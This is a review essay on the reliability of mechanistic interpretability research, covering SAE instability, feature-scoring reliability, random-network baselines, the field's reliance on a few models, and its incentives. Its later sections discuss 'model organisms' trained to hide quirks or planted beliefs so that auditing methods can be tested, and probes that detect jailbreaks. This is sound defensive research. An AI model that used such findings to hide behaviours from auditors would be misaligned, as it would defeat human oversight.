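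The judges' scores tended to rise and fall together, which suggests they applied the criteria in similar ways. But they could agree and still all make the same error, such as accepting a standard method that does not support the claim. The human experts' scores differed more between systems than the language models' scores did. Wang, Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that experts are more sensitive to subtle mistakes in method.

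The weaker systems' problems show that a failed replication can be weak evidence against the original claim. AI Scientist often used up its budget dealing with missing software and unusual file layouts, and ended up running only a minimal experiment. In one case Claude Code replaced the required specialised technique with a more common one. It also changed the model's activations by a fixed amount, whereas Mechanist first used separate data to find a suitable strength. If Claude Code had then found no effect, the claim might have been false, or the substitute technique might have been too crude to detect a real effect.

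The paper on Mechanist reports that a model trained only on safe laboratory advice can become less safe if an unsafe model wrote the advice. The main text names Qwen3.5-9B as the starting point for the unsafe model, but the appendix names Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Correcting the wrong sentence would tell replicators which one to use. The difference could matter because both models start from the same base in the standard version of this experiment.

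### Different choices on the same model

Corrections of that kind do not help when two careful teams get different answers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is itself a trained network, with its own random seed, separate from that of the model it is meant to explain. Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn different features. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as one reason to doubt SAEs. For instance, one SAE might have a single feature for legal text while another has separate features for contracts and court rulings, and both could reconstruct the model's activations about equally well.

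Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same model can produce different lists of features without anyone having made a mistake, because many different lists can satisfy an SAE's training objective. Researchers can train several SAEs and keep the features that recur, but they cannot treat any one list as the definitive list of the model's concepts. They also cannot conclude that a model lacks a concept because one SAE has no feature for it.

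Results also depend on the text used to train the SAE. Arditi and colleagues had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tried to express this direction as a combination of a few SAE features in a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. An SAE trained on web text failed to do this. Its most relevant feature was coarse and less effective than the original direction at changing the model's behaviour. An SAE trained on chat data for the same model did better.

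*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that SAE features are brittle, but describes it differently from the original post. In the paper's account, a refusal feature identified in chat data stopped working when the model received web text. The original post opens with a different problem, that an SAE trained on web text can miss refusal. Users can fix that by choosing more suitable training data, but if a feature's meaning changes between contexts, even a well-trained SAE will mislead a careful user. The post, which presents its results as preliminary, is therefore weak evidence that features change meaning in this way.

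Researchers who search for circuits face similar choices, including which prompts to contrast and how to replace the components they remove. Méloux and colleagues cite earlier work, some of it their own, in which minor changes to these choices led to different circuits. The earlier work also found several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour in networks small enough to search exhaustively. This can happen when a network has two parallel pathways, A and B, each of which can do a task alone. A circuit containing only A and a circuit containing only B both pass the usual test of faithfulness.

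### How stable are the scores?

A large SAE has too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have language models do it. One model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of it. Another uses the description to predict how the feature will respond to new texts, and the feature's score depends on how accurate the predictions are. Researchers use these scores to choose features for further study and to compare SAE designs.

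van der Ben and colleagues, whose work appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether a feature keeps its score when someone repeats the procedure. They took about 250 features per experiment from SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

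Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between different features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's score when the procedure changes. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues consider good. An ICC near 0 means that a feature's score in one run does not help predict its score in the next.

The table gives the ICC for two of the four scoring methods tested, with Pythia first and Apertus second. In simulation, the language model predicts how strongly each token activates the feature. In detection, it only has to identify the passages that activate the feature.

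| What changed | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of example texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 |
| Collection the texts came from | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 |
| Model that writes the descriptions | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
| Wording of the descriptions | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 |

Rewording a description hardly affected the scores, but drawing new examples from the same collection changed them almost completely. The scores apparently depend far more on which examples are drawn than on the feature. Two random lists of ten from a pool of 250 features would share 0.4 features on average. When features were scored by simulation or detection, the top ten from one draw overlapped with the top ten from another about as much as random lists would, or less. A researcher who chose the top ten for closer study could easily have ended up with ten others from a different draw.

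Differences between collections of texts are harder to interpret. A feature that scores well on web text and badly on computer code may be specific to web text. But van der Ben and colleagues found the same instability between two general collections of web text, where this explanation is much less convincing.

Averaging over several draws should help, at least with detection. If one draw has reliability $r$, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average over $k$ draws:

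$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

By this formula, detection would need about 14 draws per feature to reach a reliability of 0.75 on Pythia and about 40 on Apertus. That is demanding but feasible, so the fault lies in the practice of using a single draw. More draws would not fix simulation, because its reliability across draws was about zero and averaging cannot recover a difference between features that the scores do not contain.

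Van der Ben and colleagues also conclude that the scores are a poor basis for comparing SAE designs. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. These figures somewhat overstate the difficulty, because comparing designs involves averaging over many features, which cancels much of the noise in individual scores. But even the mean simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the collection of texts, so papers that use different collections are hard to compare. The differences between designs also depended on the scoring method. Two designs that differed by 0.44 standard deviations under simulation scored almost the same under another method.

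### What should a method find in a random network?

A stable result can still be an artefact. The random language model in the dead-salmon exercise would give much the same answer every time someone probed it for sentiment. Méloux and colleagues turn their suggested comparison with random networks into a formal test. A researcher applies the method to $B$ of them, counts the number $n$ that score at least as well as the trained network, and computes

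$$p = \frac{1+n}{B+1}.$$

A small $p$ means that random networks rarely do as well. Méloux and colleagues ran this test on probes, using 20 random networks. In BERT, an older language model, probes on every layer predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. In Pythia-160M, probes for the locations of named places clearly beat the random baseline in the final layers.

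But twenty networks are too few for firm conclusions. The smallest possible value of $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer passes at the usual 5% level only if it beats all 20. This version of BERT has 12 layers, and testing each one separately risks the same error that produced the salmon result. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 12, which would require at least 239 random networks.

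The salmon analogy is also imperfect, because a random network does respond to its input. It gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn that reviews containing "awful" tend to be negative. The random network's activations therefore also carry information about sentiment. The null test rules out the further inference that training put the information there. Similarly, Méloux and colleagues cite reports of SAEs recovering apparently interpretable features from random networks, and some of those features may correctly describe patterns in the text.

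Lee and colleagues rate four kinds of method on whether their claims are falsifiable, predictive and reproducible. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong, and predictive if it lets researchers forecast behaviour on new inputs. To be reproducible, an interpretation must hold on unfamiliar inputs as well as give the same number when the measurement is repeated.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
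|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models are networks designed to make decisions through concepts chosen by experts. Lee and colleagues' ratings are judgements offered in support of an argument, not experimental results. Probes are the only method rated a clear pass on reproducibility, and they also detected sentiment in random networks.

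### Why careful work can still give several answers

Méloux and colleagues blame non-identifiability, and they sketch a way to turn that analogy with statistics into a formal definition. They suggest treating an interpretability method as a statistical estimator, a procedure that infers something unknown from limited data, as a pollster infers a country's opinion from a sample. The unknown here is the best explanation of a network, and "best" has no meaning until the researcher has specified three things: the questions that the explanation should answer, the forms it may take, and a measure of error. The aim is then to find the explanation $e$ with the smallest average error,

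$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(C),\,S_e(q)\big)\big].$$

In this formula, $\mu$ is the chosen distribution of questions, $q(C)$ is the network's actual answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that follows from the explanation, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. The task is identifiable if only one explanation, not counting trivial variations of it, has the smallest error.

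The network with pathways A and B shows that identifiability depends on which questions a researcher asks. If the only question is whether a circuit still performs the task when the researcher removes everything else, "A alone" and "B alone" both have zero error, so the task is not identifiable. Suppose the researcher also asks what happens after removing A from the full network. If "A alone" were correct, the network would fail, but it still works through B. Removing B refutes "B alone" in the same way. Only the explanation that includes both pathways, with either one sufficient, is correct for every question.

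Lee and colleagues describe a case where the choice of data causes the ambiguity. If a translation model is tested on sentences in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that activates on all of them might represent "doctor" or "male". Only "doctor" would suggest that the model infers gender from profession. To tell which it is, it would help to add a few sentences about female doctors or male nurses, but not more of the same kind.

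In both cases, a better experiment can resolve the ambiguity, so non-identifiability is not always a permanent limit of the method. But the number of rival explanations grows very quickly with the size of the network. There are more than $10^{28}$ ways to choose 26 attention heads from the 144 in GPT-2 small. With more candidates, it is more likely that a wrong one will fit the measurements by chance, and nobody can run enough interventions to test them all. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that asking a wider range of questions distinguishes between more explanations but requires far more data. They recommend that researchers report how uncertain they are about an explanation, for example by giving all the circuits compatible with their measurements.

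Researchers do not know how many rival explanations a behaviour in a large language model usually has. The exhaustive searches that found incompatible circuits were possible only in toy networks, where the same behaviour may have more or fewer rival explanations than in a model trained on ordinary text.

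## Why do so many studies use the same few models, and does it matter?

Researchers can choose from more than a million trained models on Hugging Face, the main public library of such models, as Biecek, Longo and colleagues note in *The Case for Model Science* (2026). Yet Sharkey and colleagues found that most mechanistic interpretability work had covered only three families: convolutional networks, which process images; BERT, which reads a whole sentence at once and fills in missing words; and GPT-type models, which predict the next token from those before it.

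Sharkey and colleagues gave examples to support this judgement, but no count. The GPT-type family is also very broad and includes nearly all of today's chatbots. Studies of GPT-2 small and of a recent Qwen model both count as work on GPT-type models, so the list of families understates how often researchers reuse the same individual networks.

### What has anyone counted?

Nobody appears to have published a count of the models used across all of mechanistic interpretability. The closest is *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 articles, published up to July 2025, on what language models know about syntax. Of the 3,074 separate results it recorded, 30% came from BERT alone and 58% from BERT and its variants combined.

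These figures count results, so a study that tested BERT on fifty grammatical constructions counts for more than one that tested GPT-2 on two. Only 140 of the articles were mechanistic, and the rest used probes or tested how well models handle grammar. BERT's share of mechanistic work on other topics could be much lower. Still, the review shows how far a research community can concentrate on one model without anyone deciding that it should. Graichen and colleagues attribute BERT's popularity to its early release, strong performance and suitability for many research questions, none of which is a reason to think that BERT is typical of language models.

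### How a model becomes the default

Small models are easy to run. GPT-2 small's parameters take up half a gigabyte at four bytes each, so the model fits on an ordinary laptop. Researchers who want a newer model usually choose one that fits on the processor they have. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count the letters in a word, used twelve models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on a single graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory. The largest had 9 billion parameters, which take up 36 gigabytes at four bytes each. A model with 32 billion parameters would need 64 gigabytes even at two bytes each, plus memory for any saved activations.

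Software support is another reason researchers reuse the same models. Sawant and Krejčí explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) that machine-learning software is usually designed for training models, which makes it awkward for taking trained ones apart. TransformerLens, a free library originally developed by Neel Nanda, lets a researcher save, change, remove or replace the activations of models such as the GPT-2 family while they run. Anyone who picks a model the library does not support has to write the code for this first. The letter-counting study also used TransformerLens, so its newer models were ones the library supports. For GPT-2 small, researchers can also download ready-made SAEs, including a set for all its layers that *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* cites.

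Earlier results also give researchers a reason to keep using the same models, even when they have the hardware to run larger ones. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) needed tasks with reference circuits, which other researchers had already worked out. It used GPT-2 small for three tasks: the Mary-and-John task, completing a range of years, and acronyms. For a fourth, on code documentation, it used the four-layer model in which earlier researchers had found the reference circuit. The experiments ran on H100s, processors that can handle far larger models, so a shortage of memory does not explain the choice of GPT-2 small. A larger model would have had no agreed circuit to compare the results against.

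Peer reviewers may also push researchers toward the same few models. A reviewer who knows the Mary-and-John circuit can judge a new result about it quickly, and may ask how a new method performs on it. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much reviewers affect which models researchers choose.

Each study of the default model makes the next one easier, because it leaves behind code and another result for comparison. Suppose that preparing tools, SAEs and a few reference circuits for a newer model would take six months. A researcher with a one-year project would be unwise to attempt it, even if twenty others would benefit. If all researchers reason this way, they will all keep using the old model, including those who think they would learn more from the newer one.

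But the default models do change. Most early work in the grammar literature used models that read in both directions, such as BERT, and GPT-type models came to dominate later. The letter-counting study shows a similar move from GPT-2 to newer families. Researchers seem to switch once a new family is popular and well supported by tools, so they may end up with a new set of standard models that has much the same limits on size.

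### What is the case for concentrating?

Geneticists have studied the fruit fly for more than a century, at first partly because it is cheap to keep and breeds quickly. It became more valuable as they mapped its genes and kept stocks of flies with known mutations, because someone who found a new mutation could compare it with thousands of others. Researchers who build tools and reference circuits for GPT-2 small are doing something similar. The model is also more uniform than a fly stock, since every laboratory that downloads it has exactly the same parameters.

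A shared model also makes disagreements easier to diagnose. If two teams use different methods, one on GPT-2 and the other on Qwen, and find different circuits, the disagreement could come from either the models or the methods. The conflicting reports about induction heads in Pythia-160M are easier to sort out because both studies examined the same model with different tests.

The comparison with biology is weaker as a reason to expect findings to transfer. A discovery in a fly can be informative about a person because flies and humans inherited many of the same genes from a common ancestor. Two networks trained from scratch inherit nothing from each other. They may be alike because they have similar designs and data and the same task of predicting text, but researchers have to test how far the resemblance goes.

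Using the same model does not guarantee that studies' results can be combined. Graichen and colleagues found more than 80 methods across the 140 mechanistic articles in their review. They tried to combine the findings, but when they sorted the articles by method and grammatical phenomenon, the groups were too small and too varied. They instead counted how many articles reported evidence of grammatical knowledge. Fruit-fly geneticists, by contrast, study the same species and can also describe a mutation in terms that other laboratories will recognise.

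### The argument from single patients

Biecek and colleagues defend close study of individual models with an argument from neuropsychology. Much of what scientists know about memory comes from one man, H.M., whom the psychologist Brenda Milner studied for over fifty years. His case showed that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, helps to form lasting memories. Biecek and colleagues also cite Alfonso Caramazza, who argued in 1986 that a single patient can be more informative than a group, because averages hide differences between patients.

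Suppose five patients can read but cannot name objects, and five can name objects but cannot read. The group averages 50% on both tests, which looks like a mild general impairment that none of the ten has. Any one patient would be better evidence than the average that reading and naming can fail separately. Averages over networks can mislead in the same way. If some networks add with the Clock algorithm and others with the Pizza algorithm, their average would describe neither.

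This is a good argument for studying some models in depth, but not for choosing GPT-2 small. H.M. was informative because his injury was unusual, whereas researchers mostly choose GPT-2 small because it is convenient. Biecek and colleagues themselves call for deep studies of "high-impact" models, and note that people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 700 million times by late 2025 and built more than 180,000 others from them. By that standard, a Qwen model would be a much better candidate for long-term study.

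The inference from H.M. to other people also depends on human brains organising memory in broadly the same way, and the question here is whether language models are alike in this sense. Biecek and colleagues write that the induction heads found in GPT-2 "remain relevant to understanding GPT-4", but OpenAI has not released GPT-4's parameters, so outside researchers can only infer this from other models. Biecek and colleagues accept that a single case is not enough to generalise from. They describe single cases as a source of hypotheses, and say that group studies must test how generally those hypotheses hold.

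### What can go wrong with a sample of convenience?

Psychologists have faced a similar problem with their human subjects. Many studies that claimed to describe people in general had recruited only Westerners, often university students, and some of the results did not hold elsewhere. The mistake was to treat these subjects as representative without checking, not to study them at all.

GPT-2 small is unusual by current standards. It dates from 2019, and the largest model in Schiffman's cross-family study has about 260 times as many parameters. It also lacks the shared attention parts that, if Venkatesh is right, concentrate circuits in fewer heads. BERT differs more from current models because it can use the words after a token as well as those before it. Of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, 59% examined only models that read in both directions, 28% examined only GPT-type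 models, and 13% examined both. Most of these studies therefore don't directly test whether a finding in BERT holds in the kind of model that people now use.

Studies also concentrate on English, which was the only language in 69% of the articles and was included in 91%. Graichen and colleagues analysed 1,557 accuracy scores from 76 studies, covering 113 languages. They placed each language on a five-level scale of digital support, meaning the data and software available for it. Accuracy was about 6.5 percentage points higher with each step up the scale, or roughly 26 points higher at the top than at the bottom. These figures are approximate because the studies used different test sentences, and they don't show how the models reach their answers. But a mechanism that handles grammar well in English may be weaker or missing in a language where the model makes many more mistakes.

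The default models may also have quirks that come from one training run. Everyone who downloads GPT-2 small gets the weights from the same run, and the comparisons between seeds suggest that another run would have differed in many details. More papers on GPT-2 small would describe it more accurately, but they would not show which of its features are specific to that run.

Researchers can keep a standard model for comparison and add a different one. For example, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated a study of how models choose between a fact they have learned and a contrary statement in the prompt. It ran the experiments on GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, as the original study had, and then on Llama 3.1 8B. Adding one model can show that a finding does not generalize, but it is not enough to establish generality.

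### Tools that suit the standard model

Years of work on one model may also shape the methods. GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, was the usual standard in research on image networks. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared it with eight other networks to find out whether larger networks, or networks trained on more data, were easier for people to understand.

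They tested individual units, which are roughly the image-network equivalent of neurons. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would give a score of 50%. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

When the examples were ordinary photographs, people were right about 80% of the time, with little difference between networks. None of the other eight networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and two of the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT, did worse.

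Zimmermann and colleagues also used artificial examples, which a computer makes by adjusting an image until it strongly activates a unit. Other researchers had tuned most of the settings on GoogLeNet. For each network, Zimmermann and colleagues adapted the two settings they considered most important, but they could not revisit them all. GoogLeNet may therefore have done well with artificial images partly because the settings suited it.

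Photographs do not depend on those settings, so they provide a fairer comparison. However, Zimmermann and colleagues followed earlier work in choosing GoogLeNet's units only from the last layer of each main block, while they drew units from a wider range of layers in most of the other networks. This would have helped GoogLeNet if units at the end of a block are easier to interpret.

One finding from GoogLeNet, the standard model, did hold for other networks. Earlier experiments had shown that photographs help people more than artificial images do, and Zimmermann and colleagues found the same in every network for which they made artificial images. The methods researchers had refined on GoogLeNet did not extend to vision transformers, and there was no generally accepted way to make artificial images for them, so Zimmermann and colleagues left the two transformers out of this comparison.

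### Models trained to have a known quirk

When researchers test an interpretability method on an ordinary model, nobody knows the right answer, so they also train models to have a particular odd or harmful behaviour and see whether the method can find it. For example, a model might give clues about a secret word without revealing it. Researchers call these models "model organisms", although a standard model such as GPT-2 small is the closest equivalent of the geneticist's fruit fly.

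The usual way to make a test model is to take a finished chat model and train it further on examples of the chosen behaviour. This can leave obvious traces. A researcher can run the test model and the original on the same $N$ pieces of text, subtract one set of activations from the other, and average the differences:

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{test}} - h_i^{\text{original}}\right).$$

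Extra training on a narrow subject changes a model's activations. Averaging this change at one layer over many texts, then adding a multiple of the average to a model's activations while it writes, often makes it write about that subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found such traces in 33 test models, even when the texts used to compute the average had nothing to do with the trained behaviour. The traces completely overpowered those of ordinary chat training. The paper concluded that these models were unrealistic, and recommended mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the extra training.

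*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the training technique matters. It compares seven techniques for teaching two small models, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it, three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian dishes when discussing food, and bringing up submarines when discussing military matters.

Six of these techniques add a separate round of training to a finished model. This training can use conversations that show the behaviour, documents that describe it indirectly, or pairs of answers in which the preferred one shows the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues tried each kind of data alone and mixed half and half with unrelated data. The seventh technique is more realistic because the behaviour arises during ordinary training. OLMo's developers released its training data and procedure, so Szablewski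 and colleagues could alter a small part of the data and repeat one of the model's original training stages, in which it learns from pairs of answers. They used the same kind of altered data with Gemma.

A method might do better on one model simply because the behaviour is stronger there. To prevent this, Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until each version showed its behaviour about equally often when prompted on the relevant subject. The rates were within 6 percentage points of the realistic version's, except for two of the cake models, which were slightly outside that range. On other subjects, the models showed the behaviour in 0.14% of responses on average.

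Success still varied widely. The table shows the average success rate for activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The "students" are models that learned a behaviour only by imitating the answers of a test model, their "teacher".

| Test models | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| All models trained directly | 41.1% |
| Realistic technique only | 10.8% |
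| Students of conversation-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained on pairs in a separate round | 6.0% |
| Students of teachers trained realistically | 4.8% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that separate rounds of training may be easy to detect partly because their data are written in an unnatural style. A student learns from its teacher's normal answers, so it does not pick up that style. Training students would therefore produce difficult tests without anyone having to repeat a model's original training.

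The other results showed few simple patterns. The technique that left the clearest traces for one behaviour often did not do so for another, and the rankings sometimes changed between OLMo and Gemma. Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the behaviour harder to find. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo, it made the behaviour substantially harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, but Szablewski and colleagues tested this only on the cake models, whose behaviour was hard to detect anyway.

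The first version of the work, which Szablewski and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, covered 54 models and also tested SAEs. The later version covers 61 models and 96 students, and moves the SAE results to an appendix because they contained little valid signal.

### Why one training technique makes a misleading benchmark

A benchmark with many behaviours may seem varied, but if its developers used the same technique for all of them, every score depends on that technique. Suppose that a method's success depends on the behaviour and on the training technique, and that the two effects simply add up. If $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_t$ are their standard deviations, a benchmark that combines $B$ behaviours with each of $T$ techniques has an average score whose typical error is

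$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{B} + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{T}}.$$

If both standard deviations are 20 percentage points, a benchmark with 25 behaviours and one technique has a typical error of about 20 points, nearly all of it due to the technique. A benchmark with five behaviours and five techniques also has 25 test models, but its typical error is about 13 points. Adding more behaviours to the first benchmark could never bring its error below 20 points.

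In *The Model Organism Lottery*, the ranking of techniques changed with the behaviour, so the effects do not simply add up. Testing more behaviours would therefore remove some of the variation between techniques, but not a consistent difference. Activation oracles and steering with activation differences had their worst or second-worst results on the realistically trained models for essentially every behaviour. A benchmark without realistically trained models would overstate how well both methods work, however many behaviours it included.

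Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers test every method on models made with many different techniques, and that nobody draw conclusions from one test model alone. They also want developers to compare models that show the behaviour equally often, and to report the rates.

Using more techniques reduces the error only if some of them resemble the way unwanted behaviour arises in real models. Even the realistic technique changed only one late stage of training, and Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours learned earlier to be harder to detect. Their models had about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so deception in a much larger model might leave different traces. The most successful methods in their tests generally needed the original model for comparison, and an auditor of a new frontier model may not have a version known to lack the behaviour.

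## How do careers, publication and funding shape what gets studied?

Checking whether a circuit exists in a second model can take as much work as finding a new one in the first. A researcher with time for only one will consider which is easier to publish. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* argues that the field rewards novelty. Conferences can accept a paper for its new method without evidence that the method is useful in practice, while reviewers may dismiss a practical application as "merely engineering".

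In most of machine learning, researchers who propose a new method, such as an image classifier, have to show that it beats existing ones on an accepted test. Interpretability has no test that is as widely accepted, so weak methods can survive. Engineers therefore have little reason to adopt interpretability methods, and researchers miss the feedback that might expose the weak ones.

This argument is about practical use, but it probably also applies to replications, which don't offer new methods either. Nobody seems to have compared how often conferences accept interpretability replications and papers on new methods, or followed the careers of the people who write them.

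The paper's one figure comes from a 2025 ICML workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of submissions drew explicit criticism from at least one reviewer for being insufficiently actionable. Researchers presumably sent this workshop papers they considered practical, so the share in the whole field may be higher. But one critical reviewer was enough for a paper to count. If each paper had three reviewers who judged independently, each would need to object to only about 8% of papers, since $1-(1-0.079)^3 \approx 0.22$. The figure also doesn't show why researchers wrote impractical papers, so it can't confirm that incentives were the cause.

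### Evidence from citations

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) analysed 185,384 papers connected by citation to ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language processing, between 2018 and 2023. They counted any paper that aims to deepen understanding of language-processing systems as interpretability research, so mechanistic work is only part of what they measured.

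Other researchers often cite interpretability papers. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from that year. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield, and other subfields also got most of their citations from outside.

The reasons researchers cite these papers are more informative about whether findings accumulate. Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, labels citations by purpose. By its labels, researchers cited influential interpretability papers most often as background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results. Someone who repeats or extends a finding would normally compare results, so this is roughly the pattern we would expect if few researchers were repeating or extending findings. The evidence is weak, though, because such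 comparisons may be rare in other subfields too.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* cites the study as evidence that interpretability has mostly influenced how people think, without changing how they build models. Mosbach and colleagues were more positive. They examined 456 papers from other subfields that Semantic Scholar marked as highly influenced by one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. Over a third of these proposed new methods. However, 28 of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability were not highly influenced by any interpretability work. Interpretability seems to have contributed to many new methods but not driven the best-known models and datasets.

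Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Most thought progress in language processing would have been slower without interpretability research, but not impossible. Those who worked on interpretability rated its contribution lower than the others did. When asked what the field lacked, 25% of those who answered mentioned a unified or big-picture understanding, and 10% mentioned agreement on reliable methods. These figures probably understate how many respondents would agree with either complaint, because they had to think of it themselves. But the sample was self-selected, and 41% were PhD students, whose incentives may differ from those of established researchers.

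The citation study describes the academic side of the field far better than the side that grew up around AI safety, because its starting set did not include papers from the general machine-learning conferences or the forum posts and company blogs where much mechanistic work has appeared.

### Two communities studying the same models

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) explains how the field came to have two sides. Academic researchers in language processing were already studying how neural networks represent grammar by 2016. They started the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and ACL gave interpretability its own track in 2020.

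The other community began with research on image networks. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his work on circuits from a popular technique that highlights the pixels most important to a network's decision. His group turned to language models in 2021. Many who followed came from outside language processing, or even outside machine learning, and often worried that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Slack and Discord groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing at all because they thought it would help companies build more dangerous systems.

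The newcomers also had their own routes into research and sources of money. MATS, a training programme in AI safety, became an important entry point for people without a background in machine learning. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, gave millions of dollars in grants. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, academics then had a financial and social reason to call their work "mechanistic", since funders and prospective students were looking for that word. This shows that funding can change what researchers call their work, but it is weaker evidence that funding changes what they study, because the two communities were already using similar methods.

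The separation led to repeated work. A popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited activation patching to a 2022 paper on editing models, but other researchers had already used it on neural networks in 2020. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the founders of BlackboxNLP, complained in 2023 that a prominent paper ignored about five years of related research, including better baselines.

Researchers who did not know the older literature also missed its warnings. By 2019, academics had found that probes in badly designed experiments could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Seven years later, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether SAEs beat random baselines. In an artificial test where the true features were known, the SAEs recovered only 9% of them.

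Rediscovery can be useful, because two groups that find the same thing without knowing of each other's work have independently checked each other's results. But somebody has to notice the match and compare the results, which is difficult when one group publishes at ACL and the other posts in a Slack channel.

Saphra and Wiegreffe base their account of the split on published papers, public posts and their own knowledge of the field, and they do not measure how often researchers repeated older work. Their account is also not independent of the other two works, because they and Mosbach all later contributed to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They credit the newcomers with much of the field's popularity, energy and funding, but warn that some of this money could disappear if people concerned about AI safety lose interest in interpretability.

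### How one result set an agenda

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic reported promising results from using SAEs to divide a language model's activations into interpretable features. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a "flurry" of follow-up work and cite eleven examples from 2024 alone. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in one report that its two main goals at the time were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study their basic science, and it modelled the report's format on Anthropic's regular updates.

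Anthropic did not invent the approach. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) traces its use on language models to several groups, including Sharkey's own in 2022, and the underlying mathematics to neuroscience in the 1990s. The surge of papers after Anthropic's success probably happened partly because others followed its lead and partly because they independently recognised a good idea. Researchers already wanted a way to deal with neurons that react to several unrelated things, and Anthropic's result suggested that SAEs might provide one.

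Concentrating on one method helped researchers find specific faults in SAEs, such as a tendency to split one concept into several features, and propose improvements that others could test. They could also compete on how accurately an SAE rebuilds the original activations and how few features it needs to do so. The lack of a benchmark is therefore not the whole problem, since an SAE can score well on both measures without its features being useful for anything else.

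A wave of interest can also make a method look better than it is. Suppose a method has no real advantage, but each team that tries it has a 10% chance of finding an apparent one, through luck or a weak comparison. If twenty teams try it on different tasks, the chance that at least one will report a success is

$$1-0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

On average two teams would succeed. If the other eighteen moved on without publishing, readers would see two successes and no failures.

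### How the negative results came out

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one of these failures in 2025. They wanted a practical task on which SAEs might have an advantage, and chose detecting whether a user intends harm. They trained their detectors on one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and tested them on others. They expected a detector based on a few SAE features to work better on new jailbreaks, because it would be less able to learn irrelevant details of the training examples.

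They found instead that an ordinary probe did almost perfectly on the new prompts, scoring a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one about 99.9% of the time. Detectors based on a few SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts but worse on new ones. Retraining the SAEs on chat data helped, as Kissane and colleagues had found in another model, but did not close the gap. The team decided to give SAE research lower priority and speculated that the community was "somewhat over invested in SAEs".

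The SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find a fault in their data. Only the harmless examples included questions, so a detector could have done well by looking for question marks. Fixing this and other formatting differences also helped the ordinary probe, which slightly biased the comparison against the SAEs.

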